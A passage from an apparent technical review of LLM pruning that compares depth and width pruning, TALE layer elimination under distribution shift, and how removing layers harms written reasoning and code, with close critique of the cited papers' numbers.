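| LLM-Pruner | Width | 79% | 76% | 47% | 52% | 27 | 34 |
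| SliceGPT | Width | 81% | 82% | 81% | 66% | 15 | 25 |

Each gap has a standard error of about 5 points. With 20% removed, the average gap is 17 points for depth pruning and 21 for width pruning. With 40% removed, the averages are 28 and 30. These averages provide no evidence that either approach is more robust.

Methods of the same type differ far more than the two types do. Shortened-PPL, which removes layers, and LLM-Pruner, which narrows them, both lost about half their margin on WinoGrande while keeping around 80% or more on ARC-Easy. Shortened-Taylor, which also removes layers, lost almost nothing on WinoGrande. On these tests, how a method chooses what to delete seems to matter more than whether it deletes whole layers.

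General difficulty again explains most of the ARC gap. At 20% pruning, the equal-odds calculation used earlier for LLaMA-2-7B predicts ARC-Challenge retention to within 8 points for all six methods. At 40%, Shortened-PPL and LLM-Pruner fall 12 and 9 points below the prediction, while the other four methods stay within 8 points of it.

TruthfulQA is the closest of these benchmarks to an adversarially written test, because its questions invite common misconceptions. The distilled depth-pruned Minitron scored 38.2% on it and the width-pruned one 42.9%, against 45.0% for the dense model. But badly damaged models can also do well on it. When Ding, Zhao and colleagues removed 60% of Tulu 3 with ShortGPT, the pruned model solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval, yet scored 47.1 on TruthfulQA, slightly above the dense model's 46.8. A lower TruthfulQA score therefore does not show how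 much ability a model has lost, and a higher one may only mean that pruning removed the misconceptions.

### Sensitivity to the calibration and recovery text

Pruning can also make a model depend on the text used to prune or repair it, which matters for distribution shift because users may want the model for tasks unlike that text. Ding, Zhao and colleagues tested SliceGPT and ShortGPT on HumanEval+, a programming test with stricter checks than HumanEval, after removing 20% of Tulu 3. They used the model's own fine-tuning data, a general instruction set called Alpaca, and web text from C4. The dense model solved 77.5% of the problems in at least one of ten attempts.

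| Calibration text | Recovery text | SliceGPT (width) | ShortGPT (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 data | Tulu 3 data | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| Tulu 3 data | Alpaca | 69.7% | 11.2% |
| C4 | Tulu 3 data | 19.9% | 60.9% |
| C4 | Alpaca | 3.6% | 11.2% |

ShortGPT removed the same six layers whichever calibration text was used, so its score does not depend on that text, though it does depend heavily on the text used for retraining. SliceGPT's score depends mainly on the calibration text. With suitable calibration text, the model kept most of its programming ability after retraining on Alpaca, but with C4 as the calibration text, even retraining on the original data left it at 19.9%.

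A likely reason is that SliceGPT deletes the directions in the model's activations that vary little on the calibration text. Web pages contain little code, so calibrating on them may cause SliceGPT to delete directions that matter for programming. ShortGPT removes whole layers rather than individual directions, and the model then needs retraining to use the remaining layers for each kind of task.

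Ordinary classification tests largely hide this damage. Across the five recovery texts that Ding, Zhao and colleagues tried, ShortGPT's classification average stayed between 63.6% and 66.4%, while its HumanEval+ score ranged from 4.6% to 60.9%. A team that tested its pruned model only on multiple-choice questions could miss nearly all of the damage. The pattern comes from one method of each type, so it may not hold for depth and width pruning in general.

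### Fewer steps or weaker steps

The usual explanation for width pruning's advantage on harder tasks is that removing layers leaves the model with fewer sequential steps and gives the remaining layers unfamiliar inputs. Narrowing keeps the number of steps but limits how much information each can handle. Ding, Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind and recommend pruning depth conservatively, but they do not test the explanation separately from other differences between the methods.

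Retraining should teach the remaining layers to handle unfamiliar inputs, but it can't restore missing steps. Sreenivas and colleagues found that the width-pruned Minitron model had a lower loss than the depth-pruned one throughout retraining. This is consistent with a lasting shortage of steps, but it may also reflect the depth-pruned model's higher loss at the start. They chose to remove a consecutive block of layers because this gave 59.5% on WinoGrande before retraining. Removing a scattered set gave 50%, the same as guessing, even though it led to a lower loss on ordinary text.

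The shrinking GSM8K gap counts against the strongest version of the explanation. Tuning raised the depth-pruned model's score from 16.8% to 71.1% without adding layers, so further training could evidently fix most of its original deficit. The remaining 8.7-point gap could come from missing steps or from differences that more training would also remove.

SkipGPT keeps all the layers, but a small added network decides which attention and feed-forward sublayers to run for each token. When SkipGPT skipped 60% of this computation, Tulu 3 still averaged 71.8 on classification and 59.7 on generation, compared with 74.2 and 62.4 for the dense model. A model can apparently take far fewer steps per token if those steps are chosen separately for each token. On the reasoning model, however, SkipGPT scored only 2.7 with 20% skipped, while the dense model scored 35.7. Ding, Zhao and colleagues suspect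 that constantly changing which sublayers run made training unstable, and the training loss did stay high. If so, the low score would reflect a failure in training rather than too few steps.

Simple arithmetic may be a cleaner test. Shrestha and colleagues asked models to solve problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so the models had to combine several operations without writing out intermediate steps. Llama-3.1-8B got 58% right. After Minitron depth pruning, its accuracy fell to 13%, compared with 10% for guessing a digit. The researchers report that neither distillation nor their own fine-tuning restored the lost accuracy.

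Both Minitron models are public, so a researcher could test them on arithmetic problems with one, two and three operations. If they did equally well on one-operation problems but the depth-pruned model fell behind as operations were added, that would support the missing-steps explanation. If it fell behind equally on all three kinds of problem, the cause would more likely be a general loss of arithmetic skill.

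### Speed at equal quality

Sreenivas and colleagues measured 2.7 times the dense model's throughput for the depth-pruned Minitron and 1.8 times for the width-pruned one (1.7 in another passage of the paper). The pruned models used less memory, so they could serve 64 requests at once, compared with 32 for the dense model. This difference accounts for part of both gains and helps explain how halving the layers could more than double the throughput.

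Shrestha and colleagues found a smaller gain with milder pruning. Removing about a quarter of the layers made decoding 1.3 times as fast, close to the 1.33 expected if decoding time is proportional to the number of layers. Removing only two layers gave a speedup of 1.1 to 1.15 and preserved about 85 to 90% of the original performance.

Ding and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by pruning 37.5% of LLaMA-2-7B in different ways. Removing only whole layers gave a Penn Treebank perplexity of 105.2 and a speed of 57.9 tokens per second. Removing only individual weights, which leaves every layer in place, gave a much better perplexity of 50.5 but only 38.6 tokens per second. Splitting the pruning evenly between the two methods gave a perplexity of 66.1 and a speed of 46.9 tokens per second.

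Comparing the models at equal size therefore favours width pruning in one respect, because the depth-pruned model is faster and could keep more layers if the two were matched for speed. A straight-line estimate from the Minitron measurements suggests that a depth-pruned model with 20 or 21 layers, or about 5.5 billion parameters, would run about as fast as the width-pruned model. It would probably be more accurate than the 16-layer version, perhaps by enough to close some of the gap on MMLU. Sreenivas and colleagues did not train such a model, so their results do not show which approach gives the better model at a given speed.

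## Removing layers to raise accuracy under distribution shift

Most pruning tries to shrink a model while losing as little accuracy as possible. Task-Aware Layer Elimination (TALE), which Naim, Sharma and Asher (2025) describe in *TELL-TALE*, instead deletes layers to make a model more accurate on one chosen task, without retraining. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) argue that TALE helps only on inputs unlike those the model was trained or adapted on, because some layers distort the model's representations of unfamiliar inputs. If they are right, deleting those layers could make a model more robust to distribution shift, but TALE needs labelled examples from the new distribution to find them.

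### How TALE chooses layers

TALE repeats three steps:

1. Remove each remaining layer in turn and measure the model's accuracy on a labelled validation set from the target task.
2. Find the layer whose absence gives the highest accuracy.
3. Delete that layer for good, unless accuracy without it falls below a set limit, in which case stop.

Song and colleagues use the same greedy search in SLEB but score each trial by perplexity on ordinary text. Naim and colleagues keep removing layers until accuracy falls to 8% below the full model's, then report the most accurate model they found. Sharma and colleagues describe a stricter rule that stops the search as soon as no deletion improves the score. Removing five of 32 layers takes 150 trials, plus 27 more to confirm that a sixth deletion would not help. On one A100 GPU, a full search took about an hour for tasks with one-token answers and about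 three hours for maths problems.

The idea came from reading out predictions at intermediate layers. On many tasks, these predictions were more accurate than the final layer's. Zhou and colleagues described a similar effect, "overthinking", in early-exit encoders.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two different splits of each task's questions. GSM8K-Hard contains the GSM8K problems with more than five premises.

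| Task | Layers removed | First split, full / pruned | Second split, full / pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 5 | 87.0% / 90.6% | 89.0% / 90.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 75.9% / 78.6% | 79.4% / 80.6% |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 53.8% / 56.7% | 53.8% / 54.1% |
| MMLU | 1 | 54.9% / 59.9% | 48.8% / 53.8% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 1 | 15.1% / 37.1% | 39.0% / 59.0% |

The gains on MMLU and GSM8K-Hard are about the same on both splits. On the other three tasks, the gains are less than half as large on the second split, so part of the gain on the first split may come from fitting the choice of layers to particular questions.

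Some of the improvement may also come from better-formatted answers. Naim and colleagues had the models write out their answers, and counted an answer as wrong if it named none of the options. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.8% on WinoGrande this way, which is close to guessing, but 75.9% under label scoring. On GSM8K-Hard, eight worked examples in the prompt raised the full model to 60.7%, and then no deletion helped, so the examples and the deletion may have fixed the same problem. Format cannot explain all of the improvement, however, because deleting four layers also raised the label-scored WinoGrande result to 78.9%.

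### A regression model with a known training distribution

The training data of a large language model is so broad, and usually so poorly documented, that it is hard to tell which inputs fall outside it. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training their own small 12-layer transformer. It learns linear functions f(x) = ax + b from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Given the pairs (0.5, 0.7) and (−0.5, −0.1), it should predict 0.5 at x = 0.25, because the function is 0.8x + 0.3.

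In training, a and b came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The researchers created a distribution shift by widening this range while leaving the range of x unchanged. They then ran TALE separately for each range of a and b.

| Range of a and b | Full model's error | Error after TALE | Layers removed | Error of always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(−1,1) | 0.000008 | – | none | 0.44 |
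| U(−2,2) | 0.0405 | 0.0344 | 11 | 1.78 |
| U(−3,3) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 7, 10, 11 | 4.0 |
| U(−5,5) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 6, 10, 11, 12 | 11.1 |
| U(−10,10) | 30.7 | 28.6 | 6, 10, 11, 12 | 44.4 |

These are mean squared errors. The last column follows from the ranges and gives a sense of scale.

TALE removed no layers on the training distribution or on any range up to U(−1.5,1.5). On U(−2,2), it reduced the error by 15%. The pruned model's error on U(−1,1) was 0.0118, nearly 1,500 times the full model's. The ratio is large mainly because the full model's error was close to zero. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rose from about 0.003 to 0.11, on outputs with a typical size of 0.67.

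Pruning reversed only a small part of the increase in error, since the shift to U(−2,2) had raised the full model's error about 5,000-fold. The average error on U(−2,2) also includes the quarter of functions whose coefficients both lie inside the training range, where pruning should increase error. If it increased error there as much as it did on U(−1,1), the error on the other three quarters fell from about 0.054 to 0.042, or by 22%.

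Sharma and colleagues also checked 100 functions from U(−2,2) one by one, counting a prediction as good if its error was below the full model's average. Both models did well on 73 functions, and neither did on 15. On the remaining 12, only the pruned model did well.

For U(−2,2), one table in the paper lists layer 11 as the only deletion, while another lists layers 7 and 11. The validation error of 0.0344 was measured on the functions used to choose the layers, so the error on new functions could be slightly higher. But pruning reduced the error at every range from U(−1.6,1.6) upwards, which would be unlikely if the gain came only from a lucky choice of layers.

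The researchers considered whether pruning simply makes the model less sensitive to noise, as regularization does. They tested a related model, trained on polynomials, on the noise-free Runge function, 1/(1 + 25x²). With x between −1 and 1, removing six of the 12 layers cut the error by 61%. Over the widest range they tried, removing eight layers cut it by 97%, to 0.082.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks. The range probably refers to x, which would then run from −5 to 5. The Runge function is nearly zero on that interval except around the middle, so always answering zero would give an error of about 0.031, lower than the pruned model's. Far from the training data, then, a deletion can greatly reduce the error just by making wild predictions less extreme.

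### Fine-tuned language models

Sharma and colleagues set up a similar contrast in language models by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on either maths or code. They treated the fine-tuning task as familiar and other tests as shifted, then ran TALE on each test separately. MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and Code Alpaca is a set of programming instructions.

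| Tuned on | Test | 8B, full / TALE | 120B, full / TALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH500 (familiar) | 87.5% / 87.5% | 94.0% / 94.0% |
| Maths | MMLU maths | 36.7% / 44.1% | 47.0% / 54.0% |
| Maths | BoolQ | 83.7% / 86.7% | 93.0% / 94.0% |
| Code | Code Alpaca (familiar) | 55.0% / 51.0% | 81.0% / 78.0% |
| Code | MMLU maths | 43.0% / 45.4% | 41.0% / 44.6% |
| Code | MMLU high-school computing | 74.0% / 78.0% | 85.0% / 88.0% |
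| Code | MMLU college computing | 53.0% / 61.0% | 78.0% / 81.0% |

All ten scores on shifted tests rose, and none of the four on familiar tests did. This matches the regression result, but several details make the match less convincing.

The Code Alpaca scores fell by 3 and 4 points, although Sharma and colleagues mark both rows as cases where no deletion helped. If no layers were removed, the scores should not have changed. The two rows may show the best pruned model even though it did worse than the full one, but that would not explain the MATH500 rows.

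The paper's text and table also differ on which tests were used. In the text, the gain from 36.7% to 44.1% is on the full MMLU exam, which covers 57 subjects, but in the table the test is labelled "MMLU Math". For the 120B maths model, the text lists MMLU maths questions as the familiar test and the full MMLU as the shifted one, while the table lists MATH500 as familiar and MMLU maths as shifted.

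The scores suggest that the table is right about the 8B model. In a later experiment on the same model, the researchers report six MMLU scores between 0.367 and 0.389. Each matches a whole number of correct answers out of 270, the number of test questions in MMLU's high-school maths section. The scores of 36.7% and 44.1% also do, and would be 99 and 119 correct answers.

If so, the main language-model result is a gain of 20 correct answers on a maths test by a model tuned on maths. The test would cover the same subject as the tuning data and differ mostly in format, requiring a choice among four options instead of a written solution. The maths-tuned model also scored lower on MMLU maths than the code-tuned one (36.7% against 43.0%). Fine-tuning on long written solutions may have made it worse at multiple-choice questions, and removing layers may have undone some of that damage.

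### What counts as in-distribution

Sharma and colleagues put all 500 MATH500 problems into the 8B model's fine-tuning data, repeated each one ten times, and trained for three epochs, so the model saw each problem about 30 times. Its 87.5% score on MATH500 therefore doesn't measure accuracy on new problems. For comparison, Naim and colleagues measured 44.0% for Llama-3.1-8B with eight worked examples and no fine-tuning.

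A model that has partly memorized its test answers may need every layer to reproduce them, so the MATH500 result does not show whether pruning could help on new problems of the same kind. The fine-tuning data included 20,000 problems chosen at random from NuminaMath, a larger maths collection, and problems left out of that sample would have made a better test. The regression experiment does not have this weakness, because its test functions were new.

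Results from Naim and colleagues seem to contradict the claim that pruning never helps on familiar data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of several tasks, then ran TALE on the same task. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.7% on WinoGrande with seven layers removed, and from 42.7% to 50.9% on GSM8K with two removed.

Neither gain is large compared with its sampling error. If the WinoGrande score comes from the usual 1,267 questions, the gain is about 1.3 standard errors. Many of the paper's GSM8K-Hard scores are multiples of 1/89, which suggests that the test had only 89 questions. The fine-tuning results start from the same baseline, so they probably use the same test. With 89 questions, a gain of 8 points is about 1.1 standard errors. These results therefore neither support nor refute the claim about familiar data.

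### Choosing and testing on the same questions

TALE tries many deletions and keeps the best, so its score on the validation questions will usually be too high. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that removing any one of 32 layers leaves a model's true accuracy unchanged but changes whether its answer is correct on 10% of 270 questions. The measured difference from the full model then has a standard error of

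√(0.10 / 270) = 1.9 percentage points

The best of 32 independent draws lies about 2.1 standard errors above the average, so the search would appear to gain about 4 points in its first round even if no deletion helped. This figure is only a rough guide because real deletions are not independent, but later rounds would add to the apparent gain.

Naim and colleagues say they chose layers on a held-out split. Sharma and colleagues describe no separate test questions for their language-model experiments. If they chose layers and tested on the same questions, their 7.4-point gain on MMLU maths could partly be an artefact of the search. Even if they didn't, a gain from 99 to 119 correct answers out of 270 is only about 1.8 standard errors when the two scores are treated as separate samples. Their reported standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points come from repeated runs with different random seeds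 and don't include the uncertainty from having few questions.

Ten gains on ten shifted tests would be strong evidence that the deletions help if the test questions were separate from those used to choose the layers, because useless deletions would lower some scores. If the same questions were used for both, the search should never show a loss, because it can always keep the full model.

On the other hand, TALE has few ways to overfit because it can only choose which layers to delete, whereas fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights. Its choices also seem fairly stable. Naim and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 200, 500 and 1,000 validation questions, and each time it removed only layer 21 for MMLU and only layer 3 for GSM8K. For ARC-Easy, four of the five deleted layers were the same every time. At least some of TALE's choices therefore reflect more than noise.

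### Layers as amplifiers of shift

Naim and colleagues first looked for an explanation in mutual information, which here measures how much a layer's output reveals about the correct answer. Mutual information dropped sharply at some layers, and TALE removed some of these. But removing every layer where it dropped made the model very inaccurate, and Sharma and colleagues found that TALE also removed layers where it rose.

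Sharma and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. At each layer, every token has a vector in the residual stream. They take the vector of the last token, measure its distance from those of the earlier tokens, and average over 200 prompts:

D(l) = average over prompts of the median over earlier tokens j of ‖h_last(l) − h_j(l)‖

Plotting D against depth gives a distance profile for each kind of input. In their account, training adjusts each layer to work on vectors with the profile of familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs have a different profile, and some layers amplify the difference, so later layers receive vectors they were not trained to handle. Removing the amplifying layers should bring the profile closer to the familiar one and so improve accuracy.

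The measurements fit this account. When the regression model trained on U(−1,1) received functions from U(1,2), the distances grew through the intermediate layers to about 385. After pruning, they moved back towards the profile for familiar inputs. In the maths-tuned 8B model, distances for MMLU questions rose above those for MATH500 after layer 14. Removing layers 10, 21, 22, 24 and 25 brought the two profiles closer together.

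But removing almost any layer may shrink the distances. *Prune&Comp* found that every layer increases the magnitude of the residual stream, so a model with fewer layers will tend to have shorter vectors and smaller distances between them. Sharma and colleagues do not report a control that removes five random layers, which would show whether TALE's choices bring the profiles closer than random deletions do. MATH500 and MMLU prompts also differ in length and wording, which could affect the distances whether or not the prompts are out of distribution for the model.

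### The reversed shift

Sharma and colleagues reversed the regression experiment to test whether pruning only shrinks distances. They trained a model on U(1,2) and tested it on U(−1,1). This time the unfamiliar functions produced smaller distances than the familiar ones, and pruning increased the distances for the unfamiliar functions. In both experiments, pruning moved the profile towards the one for the training distribution.

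This is the best evidence that TALE does more than shrink the vectors. However, TALE removed nine of the 12 layers in this experiment, leaving only layers 3, 9 and 11. Such a drastic change could alter the distances in many ways, and the researchers don't report the pruned model's error. For the language models, they report only cases where pruning reduced the distances, which would also happen if pruning just shrank the vectors.

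### Linear approximations of single layers

To see what individual layers do to different inputs, Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear approximation, or surrogate, to each one. If x_i is a vector entering the layer and y_i the corresponding output, the surrogate is the matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

The gain, ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖, is above 1 when the surrogate W lengthens the vector x. A second measure, the stable rank of W minus the identity matrix, is close to 1 when nearly all of the layer's effect lies along a single direction, and higher when the effect is spread over many.

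| Layer | MMLU questions | Does TALE remove it? | Median gain | Middle 90% of gains | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Religion | No | 8.49 | 1 to over 600 | 1.0 |
| 25 | Religion | Yes | 1.09 | 0.95 to 1.30 | 1.1 |
| 3 | Maths | No | 1.22 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 33.9 |
| 8 | Maths | No | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.06 | 105.6 |
| 21 | Maths | Yes | 1.08 | 1.00 to 1.14 | 125.9 |

Layer 3 has a mild, spread-out effect on maths questions and a very strong effect along one direction on religion questions. Its weights are the same in both cases, so a layer's behaviour can depend on the kind of text it processes. This does not explain which layers TALE removes, because TALE keeps layer 3. The layers it removes have gains close to 1.

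Sharma and colleagues suggest that whether a layer lengthens or shortens vectors matters more than by how much. Layer 21 lengthens nearly every vector slightly, while layer 8 lengthens about as many as it shortens, so only layer 21 would add steadily to the distances. But on maths questions, layer 3 also lengthens nearly every vector, and by more than layer 21 does. The researchers leave testing the idea on the other deleted layers to future work.

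The extreme figures for layer 3 may also be partly due to the fitting method. Least squares gives the most weight to the largest errors, so a few tokens with enormous outputs could determine most of W. The surrogate could then show a high gain for ordinary tokens that the real layer barely changes. Measuring ‖y‖ / ‖x‖ directly would avoid this.

### Weakening or undoing a layer

The remaining tests intervene on one layer at a time. In the first, Sharma and colleagues kept a layer that TALE would remove but multiplied its update by a factor α:

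h(l+1) = h(l) + α f_l(h(l))

Setting α = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting α = 0 removes the layer. The last column assumes a test of 270 questions.

| α | MMLU accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36.7% | 99 |
| 0.8 | 37.4% | 101 |
| 0.6 | 37.0% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 37.8% | 102 |
| 0.2 | 37.8% | 102 |
| 0.0 | 38.9% | 105 |

The researchers conclude that accuracy improves steadily as the update gets weaker, so the gain must come from the size of the update rather than the break in the stack of layers. But the highest and lowest scores differ by only six questions, and each score has a standard error of about eight questions. A steady rise would also be expected if the layer lowered accuracy on these questions for any other reason, such as favouring one answer letter.

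The second test adds a realigning layer, the inverse of the surrogate W, directly after the layer that W was fitted to. Because W approximates what that layer does, W⁻¹ should approximately undo it. On MMLU's high-school maths questions, the full model scored 36.0%. Removing layer 23 gave 37.8%, and keeping it but adding the inverse gave 37.5%. Random rotations at the same point reduced accuracy to roughly chance, although they changed vector lengths by at most about 14%.

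Sharma and colleagues describe this as causal evidence for the geometric account. But a good inverse returns almost the same vector that entered the layer, and deletion passes that vector on unchanged, so the two scores should be close whatever the reason deletion helps. Every account would also predict the harm from scrambling the vectors with random rotations. The gain from deletion is only about five questions out of 270.

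It also isn't clear that TALE removed layer 23. That layer is missing from the list of five deleted layers in the distance experiment and from a slightly different list in the appendix. Elsewhere the researchers say TALE removed six layers from this model. Counting layers from 0 in some places and from 1 in others might explain part of the mismatch.

### Known and unseen shifts

Every deletion in these experiments depends on labelled examples of the shift that the model is then tested on, so the model is being adapted to a known shift. This could be useful to someone who has a few hundred labelled questions from a new task and wants a faster, more accurate model for it. Robustness usually means that a model keeps working on inputs its builders didn't anticipate, which is harder to achieve.

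In the main table of language-model results, the maths-tuned 8B model's 87.5% on MATH500 comes from the full model and its 44.1% on MMLU from a pruned one, so no single model achieved both scores. Sharma and colleagues say that removing the layers chosen for MMLU lowers accuracy on MATH500, but they don't say by how much, so the robustness gap can't be calculated. Anyone using the pruned model would also have to know in advance which kind of question was coming and switch models to match.

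Naim and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on whether the deletions transfer. For each of several tasks, they found the largest set of layers they could remove from Llama-3.1-8B without lowering its accuracy. They then grouped related tasks and, for each group, removed the layers that appeared in at least three quarters of its sets.

| Task | Full model | Shared deletions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 87.0% | 87.8% |
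| ARC-Challenge | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2% | 64.7% |
| WinoGrande | 54.2% | 50.6% |
| BoolQ | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| BIG-Bench | 75.2% | 67.2% |

Four of the six scores fell, two of them by about 8 points, so choosing layers for a group of tasks was risky even for the tasks used to make the choice. Scores would probably be no better on a task that wasn't used. Some transfer between closely related tasks seems possible, though. Naim and colleagues report that a Llama maths model without layer 12 did better than the baseline Llama on both MATH500 and GSM8K. In the regression model, TALE removed the same layer, layer 11, for all four shifted ranges in the table above.

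A proper test of transfer would take little compute on the regression model. A researcher could take the model pruned for U(−2,2) and measure its error on U(−3,3), then on a different kind of shift, such as a wider range of x. In a language model, the researcher could use most of MMLU's subjects to choose which layers to remove, then measure accuracy on the remaining subjects. If accuracy rose on those remaining subjects and fell only slightly on the model's original task, removing layers would have improved robustness to an unseen shift.

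Labelled examples from the new distribution can also be used for other methods, such as fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, TALE alone raised Llama-3.1-8B from 53.8% to 56.7%, while fine-tuning all its layers raised it to 85.0%. Fine-tuning normally needs more labelled data, so it would be fairer to give both methods the same 200 questions and test them on new ones. The two can also be combined. The model that Naim and colleagues pruned and then fine-tuned reached 87.1% on WinoGrande with four fewer layers.

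## Written reasoning and confidence after layers are removed

Researchers usually use label scoring for ANLI, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, so most of the results above show only which of a few options a pruned model ranks highest. A model can still rank options well after losing the ability to write out a solution. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight of the 32 feed-forward sublayers of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's MMLU score fell only from 62.1% to 59.1%, but its score on GSM8K, which requires written solutions to maths problems, fell from 48.4% to zero.

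### One ranking or a chain of choices

Pruning can change a model's probabilities a lot without changing its answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a dense model gives the four option letters probabilities of 8%, 2%, 1% and 1%, with the rest spread over other tokens. If pruning cuts the first to 3% and leaves the other three unchanged, the model still chooses the first option. In a written answer, the model picks every token from its whole vocabulary, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Shrestha and colleagues describe a pruned model that was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 (the product is 192), multiplied this by seven, and got the second product wrong as well.

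If a solution takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

P(whole solution correct) = p^n

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 61% chance of reaching a correct answer after 50 steps. At 97% per step, the chance is only 22%. A test of single steps would show a difference of two points between these models. These figures assume that errors are independent and that one error ruins the answer. Both are probably too low, because a model can sometimes correct a mistake and errors tend to cluster in the harder problems.

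He and colleagues looked for the point inside the model where the damage appears. The last step of the network turns the final representation into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

They removed one attention or feed-forward sublayer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the results with the dense model's. At nearly every depth the representations and the logits kept almost the same direction, while the probabilities often changed a great deal. For small changes Δz in the logits, they derive

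1 − cosine similarity of the probabilities ≈ Var(Δz) / 2

The variance weights each token in proportion to its squared probability, so changes to the most probable tokens matter most. For example, two tokens with logits of 10 and 9 have probabilities of 73% and 27%. If pruning changes the logits to 9.5 and 10, the probabilities become 38% and 62%. The cosine similarity is still 0.997 for the logits but only 0.78 for the probabilities.

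He and colleagues conclude that softmax amplifies the damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because softmax never changes the order of the tokens. A model that always writes its top-ranked token would produce the same text from the logits alone. The harmful change is already in the logits, as in the example, where the second token has overtaken the first, but cosine similarity over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens doesn't show it. Amplification matters more directly when the model samples tokens at random.

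They also found that option letters are usually among the less probable tokens, whose probabilities change less with pruning, so the ranking of the options often stays the same. Their prompts included very easy questions, such as which planet is known as the Red Planet. Options with closer probabilities may be easier to reorder.

The Mistral results suggest that answer length is only part of the problem. The table gives scores with eight attention or eight feed-forward sublayers removed and no retraining. NQ-Open consists of factual questions that usually need only a few words to answer, and MBPP requires writing short programs.

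| Test | Form of answer | Dense | Attention removed | Feed-forward removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Label | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| WinoGrande | Label | 78.8% | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| NQ-Open | A few words | 27.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K | Worked solution | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| MBPP | Program | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Removing attention sublayers lowered the model's score by a quarter on both NQ-Open and GSM8K, although GSM8K answers are far longer. Errors have little chance to build up in a three-word NQ-Open answer, so much of the drop there may come from having to find the answer in the whole vocabulary rather than choose from a list of options.

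### Mathematics and code after recovery training

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether recovery training could repair generation in four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They removed about a quarter of the layers (seven or eight in the larger models), then trained the pruned model on the unpruned model's answers to a large set of prompts. For this training they used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. Llama-3.1-8B kept an average of 90% of its score on seven label-scored tests and 63% on four generation tests.

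These simple ratios don't account for correct guesses, so the next table uses the raw scores to correct MMLU and the two ARC tests for chance. The other three tests need no correction because guessing almost never produces a right number or a working program. MBPP+ is a stricter version of MBPP. All the models had the layers with the lowest Block Influence removed and were trained on answers to prompts from Dolci, a public prompt set.

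| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 89% | 77% | 76% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 76% | 62% | 40% | 51% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 81% | 49% | 33% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 74% | 61% | 26% | 39% | 30% |

After the correction, Llama kept as much of its ability on GSM8K as on ARC-Challenge, and Qwen lost as much on MMLU as on GSM8K. Mistral kept more on MBPP+ than on ARC-Challenge, though its dense score on MBPP+ was only 13%. On average, the models kept 62% of their ability on ARC-Challenge and 44% on GSM8K. This gap is smaller than in the published ratios, and it may be partly because GSM8K is a harder test.

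Shrestha and colleagues also trained every weight of the pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems, which they considered more favourable to recovery. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. But both had scored higher after QLoRA training on general prompts, which takes less compute (60.1% for Llama and 18.2% for Mistral), so the full-weight results were not an upper limit on recovery. When they added reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, Mistral reached 28.5%, but its score dropped sharply with further training. More data or a better training method might recover more, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

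Their single-digit arithmetic test helps separate lost skill from accumulating errors because the model only ranks ten digits and writes no text. This makes the test a form of label scoring. Removing a quarter of the layers still cut average accuracy to 29%, and fine-tuning repaired only part of the loss. Label scoring can therefore detect this kind of damage when the questions require the damaged skill, but MMLU and HellaSwag mostly test other skills.

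Coding depends on a similar basic skill. In one program, a pruned model opened an index with a square bracket and closed it with a round one, which stops the program from running. Undefined variables and unbalanced brackets remained common after fine-tuning.

### Longer reasoning at test time

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and normally do better when they can write more. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removed one to three layers from two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Two of its methods deleted layers, chosen either by Block Influence or by taking the deepest ones except the last, and the third, LaCo, merged neighbouring layers. As Qwen3-8B lost more layers, its MMLU score declined slowly, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, dropped sharply after a single deletion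 and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, averaged over the three methods, with different limits on the length of the reasoning.

| Limit in tokens | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 1,024 | 31.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 4,096 | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

Wang and colleagues write that the benefit of longer reasoning collapses when two layers are removed. In these averages some benefit remains, since the score still nearly doubles from the shortest token limit to the longest. The bigger change is the drop in overall scores, as the model did worse with 8,192 tokens and two layers removed than with 512 tokens and one layer removed.

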